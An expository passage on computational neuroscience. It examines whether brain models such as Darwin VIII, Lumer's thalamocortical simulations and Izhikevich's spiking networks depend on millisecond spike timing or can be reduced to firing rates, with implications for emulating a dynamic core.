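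Anyone who counted spikes over 20 milliseconds would miss the alternation and find both sets of groups active. In this test, though, each group's preferred direction already reveals which pattern it is responding to, so an observer with only slow rates could sort the groups correctly. The model itself used timing to link them.

### The 1992 model

In *Reentry and the problem of integrating multiple cortical areas*, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1992) addressed binding across different kinds of feature. Their model has nine visual areas in three streams, for form, colour and motion. Its units have a phase variable that stands for short-term correlations in timing, so the model can represent two groups as firing together without simulating their spikes.

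The model also has a simulated reward system and a motor system, and it learned to make saccades (quick eye movements) to preferred objects. According to Edelman, it could tell apart two or more objects in the same scene wherever they were. He concludes that reentry and temporal correlation are sufficient for binding, without a master area. The result leaves open whether reentry would be sufficient without temporal correlation.

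The test was also easy. Seth, McKinstry and colleagues point out in *Visual binding, reentry, and neuronal synchrony in a physically situated brain-based device*, a short account of their later work, that the 1992 model was shown only a limited set of shapes, all at the same scale, and was never tested in a rich and noisy environment. They set out to address these limits with a robot.

### How a unit gets its phase

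*Visual binding through reentrant connectivity and dynamic synchronization in a brain-based device* (Seth, McKinstry and colleagues, 2004) presents the robot Darwin VIII as a test of binding by synchrony. The robot has a camera, microphones and wheels. A simulated nervous system with 28 areas, 53,450 units and about 1.7 million connections steers it. The team's patent, *Mobile Brain-Based Device for Use in a Real World Environment* (Seth, McKinstry and colleagues, 2009), gives the equations.

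Each unit represents roughly 100 neurons. Its rate runs from 0 to 1 and corresponds to their average firing over about 100 milliseconds. Its phase is one of 32 bins around a circle. The patent describes the phase as a way to get some precision in time without the computation needed to simulate every neuron's spikes.

At each step, a unit collects its inputs in a table with one entry for each of 32 phase bins. An ordinary input adds a bump about five bins wide, centred on the sender's phase, and the bump is taller if the sender's rate is higher or the connection is stronger. Signals from the senses have no phase, so the unit spreads them evenly over all the bins.

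The excitatory reentrant connections between areas follow a different rule, modelled on a type of receptor that works only when the receiving cell is already active. A reentrant signal has an effect only if enough ordinary input is already arriving at the sender's phase, and that effect is multiplied by the amount of that input. The signal can therefore strengthen activity that is in phase with it but cannot start activity by itself.

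The unit then subtracts a threshold from every entry and picks its new phase at random, with higher entries more likely to win. If nothing exceeds the threshold, every phase is equally likely. The new rate depends on the input at the phase the unit has just picked:

new rate = tanh(g × (input at the new phase + ω × old rate))

Here g is a scaling factor, ω sets how much activity persists from one step to the next, and tanh keeps the result below 1. Rates below a firing threshold become zero.

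Suppose a unit receives two inputs that each peak at 0.6, one in bin 8 and the other in bin 24, on the opposite side of the circle. With a phase threshold of 0.5, the unit is equally likely to take a phase near either peak. If a reentrant signal raises the first peak to 0.84, the unit takes a phase near bin 8 about 84% of the time. With g at 1 and no persistence, its rate is 0.69 if its phase is at the centre of that peak and 0.54 if it is at the centre of the other. Two inputs of 0.6 in the same bin would have given a rate of 0.83.

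An ordinary rate unit would add the two inputs and reach 0.83 regardless of their timing. In Darwin VIII, the relative timing of the inputs helps determine the next rate, so phase is one of the causes of what the network does next.

Seth and colleagues show how phases align in a network of three units. Units 1 and 2 receive steady input without a phase, and both send signals to unit 3. Reentrant connections link units 1 and 2 to each other and run from unit 3 back to both. All three units settled on a common phase within 10 steps. Without the reentrant connections, they never synchronised. Setting every connection to the same strength made no real difference, so the alignment came from the reentrant connections and did not depend on finely tuned weights.

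Ten steps may be too slow for a dynamic core. Each step of Darwin VIII's simulation took about 100 milliseconds of real time, the same period over which the rates are averaged, so the three units could take up to a second to align. That is twice the upper end of Edelman's range. The delay may come from the coarse time step rather than from reentry, since the groups in the 1991 model, which used 1-millisecond steps, were firing in alternation by about 150 milliseconds.

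### Darwin VIII finds its target

Darwin VIII explored an enclosure with black walls on which the experimenters hung pairs of coloured shapes. One shape in each pair was the target, such as a red diamond. The other was a distracter that shared the target's colour or shape, such as a red square or a green diamond, so neither feature alone identified the target. During training, the robot's approach triggered a tone from a speaker near the target, and the robot turned towards the sound by reflex. Training lasted 10,000 steps, or 15 to 20 minutes, with about 24 approaches. Then the experimenters switched off the speakers.

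They trained three versions of the nervous system, which differed in the random details of their wiring, on each of four targets. All kept the target centred in view over 80% of the time, although its apparent size varied from 8 to 27 degrees of visual angle as the robot moved.

Phase also governs what the robot learns. A plastic connection grows stronger if the two units it links are in phase, and weaker if they are out of phase. For the connections that guide target choice, the change also depends on the phase of a "value" area, S. Early in training, S responded only to the tone, and its activity was in phase with that of the units responding to the target. Later it responded as soon as the target came into view. With two objects in sight, a rule based only on slow rates would also have strengthened connections from the distracter's units, because those units were active.

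During the tests, the active units formed two circuits with different phases, one for each object. The target's circuit was larger and generally more active, as these averages from Seth and colleagues show:

| Area | Units in target's circuit | Units in distracter's circuit | Mean rate, target | Mean rate, distracter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 (colour and line orientation) | 14.8% | 11.6% | 0.829 | 0.823 |
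| IT (combinations of features) | 4.3% | 2.9% | 0.579 | 0.467 |
| S (value) | 61.3% | 10.3% | 0.537 | 0.495 |
| C (steering) | 19.0% | 10.8% | 0.626 | 0.398 |

Multiplying the share of units by their mean rate gives a rough total for each circuit. The target's total is about 1.3 times the distracter's in V4, 1.8 times in IT and 2.8 times in C. The wheels respond only to the pattern of activity in C, and the connections that carry motor output do not depend on phase. By the time the robot turns, the network has converted a difference in timing into a difference in rates.

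### What the lesions removed

To test whether reentry mattered, the experimenters cut many of the excitatory reentrant connections between areas, leaving a mostly one-way visual system. They increased the output of V2 and V4 to make up for the lost activity. Some robots had these lesions only during testing and others throughout. Both groups tracked the targets significantly worse than intact robots. The median correlation between the phases of different areas was 0.36 in intact robots, 0.21 in those with lesions only during testing, and 0.17 in those with lesions throughout.

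Seth and colleagues conclude that reentrant connectivity and dynamic synchronisation are both necessary for success in the task. The lesions support the claim about reentry, at least for this design. They are weaker evidence that synchronisation is necessary, because reentrant connections in Darwin VIII both align the phases of units and raise the rates of units whose activity matches their input. Cutting the connections removes both effects, and uniformly raising activity in V2 and V4 does not restore the selective increase in rates. A cleaner experiment would keep every connection and scramble the phases, the equivalent of spike jitter for a model without spikes. If the robot still found the red diamond, synchronisation would not be necessary for the task.

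### Could rates bind features by themselves?

A robot with no phases could probably have passed this test. Darwin VIII's V4 is a map, so a red diamond activates "red" units and "diagonal line" units at the same place. To find a red diamond, a simpler robot could give one point for red and one for diagonal lines, add up the points at each place, and steer towards the highest total. A red diamond would score 2, a red square or a green diamond 1, and a green square 0. The same method works for any of the four targets.

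Adding up points fails if the robot has to prefer both red diamonds and green squares to red squares and green diamonds. Whatever points each feature gets, the two targets have the same total score as the two distracters (red + diamond + green + square), so the targets can't both outscore both distracters. This problem didn't arise for Darwin VIII because each version had to learn only one target.

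Firing rates can also solve the harder problem if some units respond to combinations of features. Such a unit needs no phase, because its firing is enough to signal, for example, a red diamond at a particular position. Darwin VIII already has similar units in IT, each of which receives signals from three V4 units chosen at random from three different sub-areas. One unit for each of the four combinations at each of the 300 positions in a V4 map would take 1,200 units, a small addition to the model's 53,450.

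The best argument for phase is the number of units needed if each combination of features has its own. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten directions of movement make 1,000 combinations. Covering them at 300 positions takes 300,000 units, compared with 9,000 for the separate features. The brain would also need units for combinations it has never met, such as a purple diamond drifting left, whereas any two feature units can fire together the first time their features appear together. Far fewer units are needed if each responds to several combinations, because the pattern across many units can identify an object. But these patterns can be hard to separate when several objects appear at once.

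Rates could also bind features into objects through attention. Seth and colleagues describe the rival view that frontal or parietal areas direct a spotlight to one place at a time and combine the features there. The rates of "red" and "diamond" would rise together, then those of "green" and "square". Like phase, this separates objects in time, but more slowly. If each object needed 100 milliseconds, the spotlight could visit five within Edelman's upper limit of half a second. Phase is also limited, because 32 bins have room for only about six bumps that are five bins wide.

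Experiments on animals had not settled which method the brain uses. Edelman cites recordings from the visual cortex of cats in which neurons fired in step at about 40 cycles per second while a moving bar was in view, and two objects produced separate patterns of correlation. Cutting the fibres between the hemispheres abolished the correlations between them. But Thiele and a co-author reported in a 2003 paper, which the patent cites, that synchrony in the motion area MT does not correlate with whether the motion is coherent.

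Rates alone can bind features if a model has enough units and the right connections, but phase can do it with fewer units and more flexibly. An emulation also has to copy a particular brain. If that brain binds features by timing, it may lack the extra units needed to represent combinations of features, and a modeller who removed the timing would have to add connections that the original never had.

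Binding features is also a narrower task than forming a dynamic core. The definition of a core does not include matching colours to shapes, and a network could fail to bind and still be highly integrated. High phase correlation isn't enough for a core, since a robot whose units all settled on the same phase could no longer tell its two objects apart. The 1992 model predates the neural complexity measure by two years, so its success at binding did not test that measure.

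### How fine the timing has to be

A phase is an angle, so converting it to a duration requires the length of a cycle. At the 40 cycles per second recorded in cats, a cycle lasts 25 milliseconds, so each of the 32 bins covers about 0.8 milliseconds and a five-bin bump covers about 4. If a cycle lasted 100 milliseconds, the period over which the rates are averaged, a bin would cover about 3 milliseconds and a bump about 16.

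An emulation that used phase at 40 cycles per second would therefore have to preserve the timing of each group of neurons to within about 4 milliseconds, even if it updated the groups' rates only ten times a second. It would not need the timing of each neuron. If every spike in a large group shifted at random by up to 2 milliseconds in either direction, the group's 40-per-second rhythm would lose only about 4% of its strength, because the shifts largely average out. With shifts of up to 10 milliseconds, it would lose about 77%, and the phase would be much harder to read.

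Small groups make this harder. At typical baseline rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second, 100 neurons fire only about 1 to 10 spikes in a 25-millisecond cycle. At the bottom of that range, the group hardly has a phase. The phase would be clearer in larger groups and in groups that fire more because they respond strongly to an object.

Darwin VIII's rules also leave out the transmission delays and differences in rhythm found in a real brain. Under the rules, a signal arrives with exactly the sender's phase. At 40 cycles per second, a delay of 5 milliseconds would shift that phase by more than six bins, further than the width of a bump. All units also share one rhythm. If one area ran at 40 cycles per second and another at 42, their relative phase would drift by more than six bins in 100 milliseconds, so a single phase for each 100-millisecond step would no longer describe how they were aligned.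 An emulator would have to model the delays and update the phases more often.

A population rate measured over intervals of about 2 milliseconds would make a separate phase variable mostly unnecessary, because it already contains the phase, along with any drift or change of rhythm. Darwin VIII's 100-millisecond averages lose the phase, so Edelman's group had to add it as a separate variable.

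## A thalamocortical simulation with its spike times disturbed

The lesions in Darwin VIII removed both the alignment of phases and the extra activity that reentrant connections supply. Seven years earlier, Edelman and Tononi had published a simulation with Erik Lumer that disturbed only the timing of spikes. They modeled part of the visual system with spiking neurons and kept every connection intact. This was their most direct test of whether reentry depends on precise timing.

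### A rhythm that nobody programmed

Lumer, Edelman and Tononi (1997), in part 1 of *Neural dynamics in a model of the thalamocortical system*, describe a network of about 65,000 spiking neurons that models two areas of visual cortex, the parts of the thalamus that exchange signals with them, and the reticular nucleus, a thin sheet of inhibitory neurons wrapped around the thalamus. In the brain, fibres between thalamus and cortex send branches to the reticular nucleus, which inhibits the thalamus. The model therefore has loops between the two cortical areas, between cortex and thalamus, and between thalamus and reticular nucleus.

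The network produced synchronous rhythms of 20 to 60 cycles per second, so one cycle lasted between 17 and 50 milliseconds. These rhythms emerged from the neurons and their connections. In Darwin VIII, by contrast, timing mattered because the designers had written it into the equations. A unit in the 1997 model only adds up its inputs, leaks, and fires when its voltage is high enough, so if timing matters in this network, it must be because of these ordinary properties.

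Voltage leaks from a neuron, which roughly limits how long it can combine its inputs. The model's neurons had membrane time constants of 8 to 16 milliseconds, the time after which about 37% of the voltage from an input remains. This suggests that timing differences much shorter than 8 milliseconds might not affect the network.

### Jitter in a running network

Jittering spikes in a running simulation changes the activity that follows, whereas jittering recorded spikes changes only their statistics, such as the correlation between two neurons' spike counts. A simulation can't deliver a spike before the neuron has fired it, so jitter there means varying how long each spike takes to arrive. This doesn't add or remove any of the spikes being delayed, so if the receiving neurons then fire more or less often, the change in timing must have caused it.

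In part 2 of *Neural dynamics in a model of the thalamocortical system* (1997), Lumer, Edelman and Tononi jittered the spike times and looked for changes in firing rates. They found that synchrony within about 4 milliseconds significantly affected how strongly neurons responded. It also affected their selectivity, which is how much more they respond to some stimuli than to others. The effect was clearest when they jittered spikes in particular loops between cortical areas and between cortex and thalamus.

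Those loops are reentrant pathways, so timing mattered in the connections that the theory relies on, as well as in the signals from the eyes. The loops also complicate the result slightly, because neurons that change their rates send a different number of spikes back around the loop, which changes the neurons that receive them. The final difference in rates therefore combines the direct effect of jitter with any amplification or dampening by the network. This combined effect is the relevant one for the dynamic core, since a core consists of groups of neurons connected in loops.

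### Why 4 milliseconds can matter

Suppose that a neuron fires when its voltage rises 17 millivolts above rest, and that each input spike adds 1 millivolt, which then leaks away. Twenty input spikes arrive. If they all arrive at once, the voltage jumps by 20 millivolts and the neuron fires. If they arrive at even intervals, the earlier ones have partly leaked away by the time the last one comes, and the peak is lower:

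| Time over which the 20 spikes arrive | Peak with a time constant of 8 ms | Peak with a time constant of 16 ms |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 20.0 mV | 20.0 mV |
| 4 ms | 15.9 mV | 17.8 mV |
| 10 ms | 11.8 mV | 15.1 mV |
| 20 ms | 7.8 mV | 11.8 mV |

With the shorter time constant, spreading the spikes over 4 milliseconds is enough to stop the neuron from firing. With the longer one, it still fires at 4 milliseconds but not at 10. The input spike count over 100 milliseconds is 20 in every case.

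The time constant is the time a voltage takes to lose 63% of its size, but a neuron close to its threshold can fail to fire after a much smaller loss. In this example, it fails if it loses more than 15% of the full 20 millivolts. A single input decays by 15% in 1.3 milliseconds with the shorter time constant and 2.6 milliseconds with the longer one. It is therefore not surprising that a network with time constants of 8 to 16 milliseconds responds to timing differences of 4 milliseconds.

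A synchronised volley can also pass through many layers of neurons without spreading out. *Correlated neuronal activity and the flow of neural information* (Salinas and Sejnowski, 2001) cites theoretical work finding that how quickly the excitatory input rises, not the membrane time constant, limits how precisely a neuron responds to a volley. In a reentrant loop, the same groups take the place of successive layers. If jitter caused each trip around a loop to return only 80% as many spikes as the one before, and nothing else made up the loss, the volley would shrink to about a third of its size after five trips. At 25 milliseconds a trip, that would take 125 milliseconds, well within the time a core has to form.

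Timing can affect selectivity in a similar way. A row of thalamic neurons might each respond to a small spot in the visual field and all connect to one cortical neuron. A moving bar lined up with the row crosses all the spots together, so the spikes reach the cortical neuron almost simultaneously. A bar at another angle crosses the spots one after another. Each thalamic neuron may fire equally often for both bars, yet the cortical neuron will respond more to the first. *The Role of Thalamic Population Synchrony* tests this in a model cortical neuron by varying the spread of its thalamic input from 6 to 40 milliseconds, and finds that synchrony contributes directly to the neuron's preference for an angle. Usrey (2002), reviewing recordings from the connections between thalamus and cortex, also concludes that spike timing helps determine which thalamic spikes the cortex passes on.

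### Adding synchrony to a rate model

Brette gives a precise condition for replacing spikes with rates. Call the incoming spike trains x. The spiking network turns them into outgoing spike trains, S(x), and R converts any set of spike trains into rates. A rate model is a rule, f, that goes straight from incoming rates to outgoing rates. It can replace the spiking network if

R(S(x)) = f(R(x))

for the inputs that the network actually receives. Jitter creates a second set of incoming spike trains with the same slow rates as the first. If the outgoing rates then differ, no rule f can be right both times, because it starts from the same numbers and can give only one answer. In the 1997 model, then, slow firing rates do not determine the firing rates that follow.

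The outcome Lumer and colleagues measured was a firing rate, so a rate model with an added term for synchrony might well reproduce it. A model fitted without that term could still perform well while synchrony stayed the same, then fail when synchrony changed.

Salinas and Sejnowski's simulations give an idea of how badly it could fail and how complicated the extra term would have to be. They compared two model neurons with 160 excitatory and 40 inhibitory inputs each. In the balanced neuron, excitation and inhibition nearly cancel, so the average voltage stays below threshold and the neuron fires only when its input happens to fluctuate upwards. In the unbalanced neuron, excitation is stronger and drives the voltage to threshold by itself. The average rate of every input was the same in all four conditions, but Salinas and Sejnowski obtained very different outputs:

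| Timing of the inputs | Balanced neuron, spikes per second | Unbalanced neuron, spikes per second |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | about 30 | about 30 |
| Excitatory inputs partly synchronous | 67 | 45 |
| Inhibitory inputs rise and fall together 25 times a second | 59 | 30 |
| All inputs partly synchronous | 31 | 41 |

A rate model fitted to the first row would predict 30 spikes per second in every row. Adding one number for overall synchrony would not correct this prediction. Synchrony among the excitatory inputs more than doubles the balanced neuron's rate, but synchrony among all the inputs barely changes it, because surges of excitation and inhibition arrive together and offset each other. The model would need separate terms for synchrony among excitatory inputs, among inhibitory inputs and between the two kinds, as well as rules for how each changes over time.

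The balanced neuron is probably the better model of neurons in the cortex. Brette points to recordings in which a neuron's voltage spends most of its time well below threshold, as it does in the balanced case. He also shows that very weak correlations between inputs can affect such a neuron. With N inputs of equal size, the variance of the total input has one part that grows with N and another that grows with N² times the average pairwise correlation. The two parts are equal when the correlation is about 1/N, so with 1,000 inputs, a correlation of 0.001 is enough to double the variance. Few experiments could distinguish a correlation that small from zero, so a modeller who left out synchrony because recordings showed almost none might be leaving out something important.

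The extra terms are needed only if synchrony can vary separately from the firing rates, because otherwise the rule f could take account of synchrony through the rates alone. Some recordings that Salinas and Sejnowski review suggest that it can. In one experiment, monkeys waited for a signal to move that could come 600, 900, 1,200 or 1,500 milliseconds after a cue. When the signal did not come at a moment when they expected it, neurons in the motor cortex became more synchronous but their firing rates did not change.

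In another experiment, researchers recorded from the visual area V4 while monkeys attended to one of two objects on a screen. They chose the objects' contrast so that attention would change firing rates as little as possible. Attention raised the neurons' synchrony with fast local rhythms by 19% on average. Changes in synchrony were detectable 50 milliseconds after the objects appeared, but attention didn't begin to affect firing rates until about 450 milliseconds. A model of V4 that kept only slow rates would have shown the shift of attention 400 milliseconds late, a delay that takes up most of the time available for a core to form.

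These recordings do not rule out a rate model of the whole brain. The rates in some other area might have determined the synchrony in V4, and a whole-brain model would include that area. But the modeller would have to write the link between those rates and the synchrony into the equations, and Salinas and Sejnowski say that how one circuit synchronises another is still only crudely understood.

### When timing decides which group wins

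Changing the rates of some neurons is a modest effect, but Lumer's later models suggest that timing can also change the kind of activity a network settles into. *Effects of Spike Timing Underlying Binocular Integration and Rivalry* simulates what happens when the two eyes see different things. People who look at left-tilted lines with one eye and right-tilted lines with the other usually see one set at a time, while a pattern of crossed lines shown to both eyes looks stable.

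The model has a first cortical area that combines signals from the two eyes, and a second area with three groups of neurons, which prefer left-tilted lines, right-tilted lines and crossings. With conflicting images, only one of the three groups could stay highly active at a time. This pattern developed from about 200 milliseconds after the images appeared. With matching images, all three groups stayed active. Firing rates in the first area were similar in both cases, but its two groups fired more synchronously when the images matched.

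To check that timing was responsible, Lumer drove both groups in the first area from a single source. When the signals took equally long to reach the two groups, the groups in the second area were active together. When the average delays differed by 10 milliseconds, the groups in the second area competed. Lumer reports this result briefly and gives no figures for its size. Lumer found the same pattern in a model of a patch of cortex, described in *Effects of Spike Timing on Winner-Take-All Competition in Model Cortical Circuits* (2000). When firing was uncorrelated, a few groups silenced the rest, and synchronous firing prevented this. This is probably because inhibition takes a few milliseconds to act. Groups that fire together have all fired before they can suppress one another, whereas a group that fires slightly early can silence a later one.

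A simple rate model can produce winner-take-all competition, but to match Lumer's models it would also have to do so under the same conditions. If its only input were the slow rates of the first area, that input would carry almost no information about whether the second area should compete or cooperate.

A population rate measured over very short intervals would preserve both the 10-millisecond delay between groups and the volleys within them. Lumer's experiments and the jitter experiment are therefore evidence against models that use slow rates, but a model that tracked each group's population rate every millisecond or two might pass both tests.

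Such a model would still need the right response for each group. In *Encoding performance of cortical neurons*, Revah, Wolf and colleagues (2026) combined theory with experiments on neurons and found that the number of cells, their size and how quickly the background noise varies limit how accurately a population encodes information. An emulation that gave every group the same response would leave out at least the differences in cell size.

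### The case for rates in the cortex

A simulation shows only what its own neurons do, and many neuroscientists doubt that the cortex uses fine timing. In *Synchrony Unbound*, Shadlen and Movshon (1999) argue against the idea that the brain marks the parts of an object by synchronising the neurons that respond to them. One of their arguments also bears on the 1997 model. They imagine ten neurons that each send 10 spikes per second, independently, to the same target neuron. By chance, four spikes fall within 5 milliseconds about once a second, so a target that fires only for such coincidences would rarely give a false signal.

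Real cortical neurons receive far more input. Shadlen and Movshon estimate that each neuron has 3,000 to 10,000 synapses, about 85% of them excitatory, and receives several hundred excitatory spikes for every spike it fires. Every input spike therefore coincides with others in any window of 5 to 10 milliseconds, and Shadlen and Movshon see no way for a neuron to distinguish the supposedly meaningful coincidences from the rest.

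This objection is strong if synchrony is a label that other neurons must decode. It is weaker against Lumer, Edelman and Tononi's finding, which requires only that a neuron's total input has an effect. If a neuron fires 10 spikes per second and receives 300 for each one it fires, about 15 arrive every 5 milliseconds. A volley that raises this to 30 doubles the neuron's usual input, even if the neuron cannot distinguish which spikes belong together. Independent inputs would reach 30 by chance in only about 4 of every 10,000 such windows. Large surges must be more common than that in a real brain, because neighbouring neurons share many of their inputs, but a volley could still stand out.

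Their doubts about how often tight synchrony occurs are harder to answer. They point out that most reports of synchrony in the cortex use windows of 10 to 20 milliseconds, and that some peaks that researchers have counted as synchrony are 50 milliseconds wide. Slow changes in excitability that two neurons share can also produce a peak. Rhythms of about 40 cycles per second appeared at around half the recording sites in some laboratories but at only 2 to 5% in most others. If the lower figures are right, the 1997 model may be more rhythmic than the cortex it represents, and its sensitivity to 4 milliseconds may seldom matter.

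There is some evidence that tighter synchrony varies with attention. One study that Salinas and Sejnowski review counted two spikes as coincident only if they fell within 2.4 milliseconds of each other. When monkeys attended to a pattern on their fingertips, synchrony in an area that processes touch changed in 11% of the pairs of neurons, usually upwards, but firing rates changed in 78% of the neurons.

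Shadlen and Movshon also cite experiments in which changes in firing rate matched what monkeys reported seeing, even when the picture stayed the same. This correlation between rates and perception doesn't show what causes the rates, and in the jitter experiment spike timing was part of the cause.

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, make a different case for rates. They recorded from the part of the rat's cortex that processes touch from the whiskers, and estimated that one extra spike in one neuron leads to about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. If the neuron has 1,500 such targets, each has only about a 2% chance of firing an extra spike. But those extra spikes trigger others, and the pattern soon bears little resemblance to what it would have been. They conclude that exact spike patterns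 are mostly noise, and that to compute reliably, the cortex must either use rates or produce very large, fast jumps in voltage, of the kind a synchronous volley would cause. They found such jumps to be very rare.

Brette replies that a spike pattern may matter even if it can't be reproduced. Weather is chaotic, and forecasts fail beyond about two weeks, yet a sudden drop in air pressure is often followed by rain. Replacing the pressure at each moment with its long-run average would ruin the forecast. Similarly, a neuron can respond to whether its inputs arrive together on a given occasion, even if they never arrive in the same order again. Brette adds that most spike-based theories need only the relative timing of spikes in different neurons, not spikes at a fixed time after the stimulus. This answers the argument from noise, but it doesn't address the finding that large, fast jumps in voltage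 are rare, since tight volleys of spikes should produce such jumps.

Recordings conflict on that point. The review *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* cites recordings in which a neuron's voltage stays quiet for long periods and then changes sharply and briefly, as it would if many inputs arrived together. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from the whisker area in mice that were moving their whiskers to touch things. Over 70% of the spikes came in periods lasting only milliseconds after a touch, and their number varied less than random firing would predict, often as little as is mathematically possible. The noise that London and colleagues described is evidently not present everywhere, even in the area they studied. But layer 4 is where signals from the thalamus first arrive, and each touch gives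 its neurons a common starting signal, whereas groups in a reentrant loop would have to coordinate their timing among themselves.

The closest experiments to the jitter test in living animals were done on insects. Neurons in an insect's antennal lobe, which processes smells, normally fire in step about 20 times a second. Salinas and Sejnowski describe experiments in which researchers disrupted this synchrony. The lobe's neurons distinguished between smells as well as before, but the neurons they signal to became much less selective and began to respond to smells they had ignored. Further experiments found that the insects became worse at telling smells apart. Spike timing clearly has a causal role in this circuit, and disrupting it reduces selectivity, as it did in the 1997 model. Whether the same holds for the mammalian cortex is much less certain.

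In the cortex, most of the argument about spike timing has been about binding. *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping* (2005) reports that spike synchrony in the motion area MT depended little on whether features belonged to the same object. Fast rhythms in the local electric field were sometimes stronger when features shared an object, but the differences were small compared with the variation between recording sites. Roelfsema (2023) was still weighing synchrony against an alternative in which raised firing rates spread across the neurons that represent an object until all its parts are bound together. If synchrony does not bind features, there is one less reason to think that the brain needs precise timing, but timing might still help to hold a dynamic core together.

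### Firing rates and membership of the core

Lumer and colleagues measured firing rates and selectivity, but they did not calculate C_N or identify which groups formed a functional cluster. A change in firing rates is compatible with several outcomes for a core. Every group might fire less but still depend on the others as much as before, or a few groups might leave the core while the rest stayed in it.

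Jitter might even increase complexity by weakening a rhythm that synchronizes most of the network. Lumer's models of competition make this plausible, since different groups could win only when their firing was not synchronous.

One could fairly easily extend the experiment by recording the population rate of every group in the model, calculating C_N and the cluster index over windows of about 200 milliseconds, and repeating this with jitter of 2, 4, 8 and 16 milliseconds. If the cluster stayed intact while the firing rates changed, fine timing would affect how active the core is but would not be necessary for it to exist.

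If jitter broke up the cluster, a second test would be needed to find out whether a fast population rate could sustain it. Whenever a neuron fired, the simulation could send the spike along the connections of another neuron, chosen at random from the same group. The group would fire the same number of spikes in each millisecond, but the link between particular neurons and particular targets would be lost. If the cluster survived, it would depend on the precise timing of the group's volleys but not of individual neurons' spikes, and an emulation that passed on population rates every millisecond or two could probably reproduce it. If the cluster fell apart, the emulation would have to keep track of which neurons fired.

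## Spiking models in which connections learn from spike order

The connections in Lumer, Edelman and Tononi's 1997 model did not learn, so jittering it could show only how timing affects a network already in place. In a living brain, connections strengthen and weaken with use, and spike timing may help determine which ones change. If so, a core could run on firing rates from moment to moment but still depend on millisecond spike timing to develop the connections that let it form. Between 2004 and 2008, Edelman's institute published three spiking models whose connections learn from the order of spikes.

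### How spike order changes a connection

In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the strength of a synapse, the junction between a sending and a receiving neuron, changes according to which neuron fires first. The synapse strengthens if the sender's spike arrives shortly before the receiver fires, because the spike may have helped cause the firing, and weakens if the spike arrives shortly afterwards.

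The usual rule is exponential:

Δw = A₊ × e^(−t/τ₊), if t is positive

Δw = −A₋ × e^(t/τ₋), if t is negative

Here Δw is the change in strength and t is the time from the arrival of the sender's spike to the receiver's own spike. *Polychronization* (Izhikevich, 2006) sets both time constants to 20 milliseconds, A₊ to 0.1 and A₋ to 0.12. The maximum connection strength is 10, and two spikes arriving together through connections of that strength are enough to make a neuron fire.

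Two connections can change in opposite directions even if the neurons they join all fire 5 times a second at even intervals. In one pair of neurons, the sender's spike always arrives 10 milliseconds before the receiver fires, so each pairing adds 0.1 × e^(−0.5), or about 0.061, to the connection's strength. In the other pair, it always arrives 10 milliseconds after, and each pairing subtracts about 0.073. If both connections start at strength 6, the first reaches the maximum after 66 pairings, or about 13 seconds, and the second falls to zero after about 17 seconds. Because all four neurons keep the same firing rate throughout, a learning rule that used only slow rates would have to change both connections in the same way.

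### Groups that fire in a fixed sequence

Spikes also take time to travel. Izhikevich cites measured delays in the cortex of 0.1 to 44 milliseconds, and the delay between any one pair of neurons is repeatable to a fraction of a millisecond. When delays differ, spikes fired at the same time arrive at different times. Suppose neurons b, c and d connect to neuron a with delays of 1, 5 and 9 milliseconds. For their spikes to reach a at the same moment, d has to fire first, c 4 milliseconds later and b 4 milliseconds after that. If the three neurons also connect to neuron e with delays of 8, 5 and 1 milliseconds, they have to fire in the opposite order for their spikes to arrive together and excite e.

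Izhikevich, Gally and Edelman (2004), in *Spike-timing Dynamics of Neuronal Groups*, simulated 100,000 neurons with reentrant connections, a range of delays and spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Sets of strongly connected neurons formed spontaneously and, despite noise in the model, fired repeatedly in patterns precise to the millisecond. The neurons in a set fired at fixed times relative to one another but not necessarily together.

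Izhikevich's 2006 model has only 1,000 neurons, 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory. Each connects to 100 others chosen at random. The excitatory connections have delays of 1 to 20 milliseconds and are the only ones that learn. At first the whole network pulsed about 4 times a second. As the connections changed, this rhythm gave way to irregular firing and then to rhythms of 30 to 70 cycles per second, though individual excitatory neurons fired only 2 to 7 times a second.

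Izhikevich looked for time-locked groups in the wiring rather than in the spikes. He took trios of neurons, calculated when each neuron would have to fire for their spikes to reach a common target together, and traced the chain of firing that would follow. He found 5,269 groups averaging 25 neurons each, so each neuron belonged to 131 groups on average and fired at a different point in the sequence of each. None of the groups existed at the start. They kept forming and dissolving, though 471 lasted through 24 hours of simulated time.

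To see whether the groups were ever active, Izhikevich scanned the 24 hours of spikes for moments when at least half of a group's excitatory neurons fired within a millisecond of their predicted times. This happened about 7 times an hour for each lasting group. Matches were much rarer when Izhikevich played the spikes backwards, which leaves every neuron's average rate unchanged, so the rates alone do not explain the matches. But Izhikevich estimated that less than 4% of a neuron's spikes took part in an active group, which is weak evidence that the network's overall activity depends on the groups.

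A training experiment shows most clearly that spike timing shapes the connections. Every second for 20 minutes, Izhikevich stimulated the same 40 neurons one after another at 1-millisecond intervals, either in order or in reverse. Fifteen new groups formed that responded to the forward sequence and ten that responded to the reverse. In both sequences, each neuron fired once per presentation and the 40 neurons together produced one spike per millisecond. If an emulation treated those neurons as a single unit and passed on only their population rate, it could not learn to tell the sequences apart, however short its time steps.

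The dynamic core may not need that much detail. The whole 2006 network is about the size of one neuronal group in Edelman and Tononi's sense, and the time-locked groups inside it are far smaller. If a core's units are whole neuronal groups, the order in which 25 neurons fire is a detail within one unit. Izhikevich gives these sequences a larger role. He treats them as the repertoire from which experience selects in Edelman's theory of neuronal group selection, and suggests that the stream of consciousness might be a series of spontaneously active time-locked groups. He calls this part of the paper highly speculative.

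### A million neurons and one extra spike

*Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems* (Izhikevich and Edelman, 2008) describes a model with up to one million neurons and almost half a billion synapses. The model's long-distance fibres were based on a scan of a human brain, its local circuits on studies of cat visual cortex, and the responses of its 22 types of neuron on recordings from rats. Signal delays depended on fibre length and reached 20 milliseconds. The learning rule compared the time a spike arrived with the time the nearby branch of the receiving neuron fired, instead of its cell body, so a synapse could change while the neuron as a whole stayed silent.

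Before this network had learned, Izhikevich and Edelman started it with a few random spikes, and its activity soon died out. They then added weak random signals, about one per second at every synapse, and let the connections learn for 30 minutes of simulated time. When they switched the signals off, the network stayed active for the next 30 minutes.

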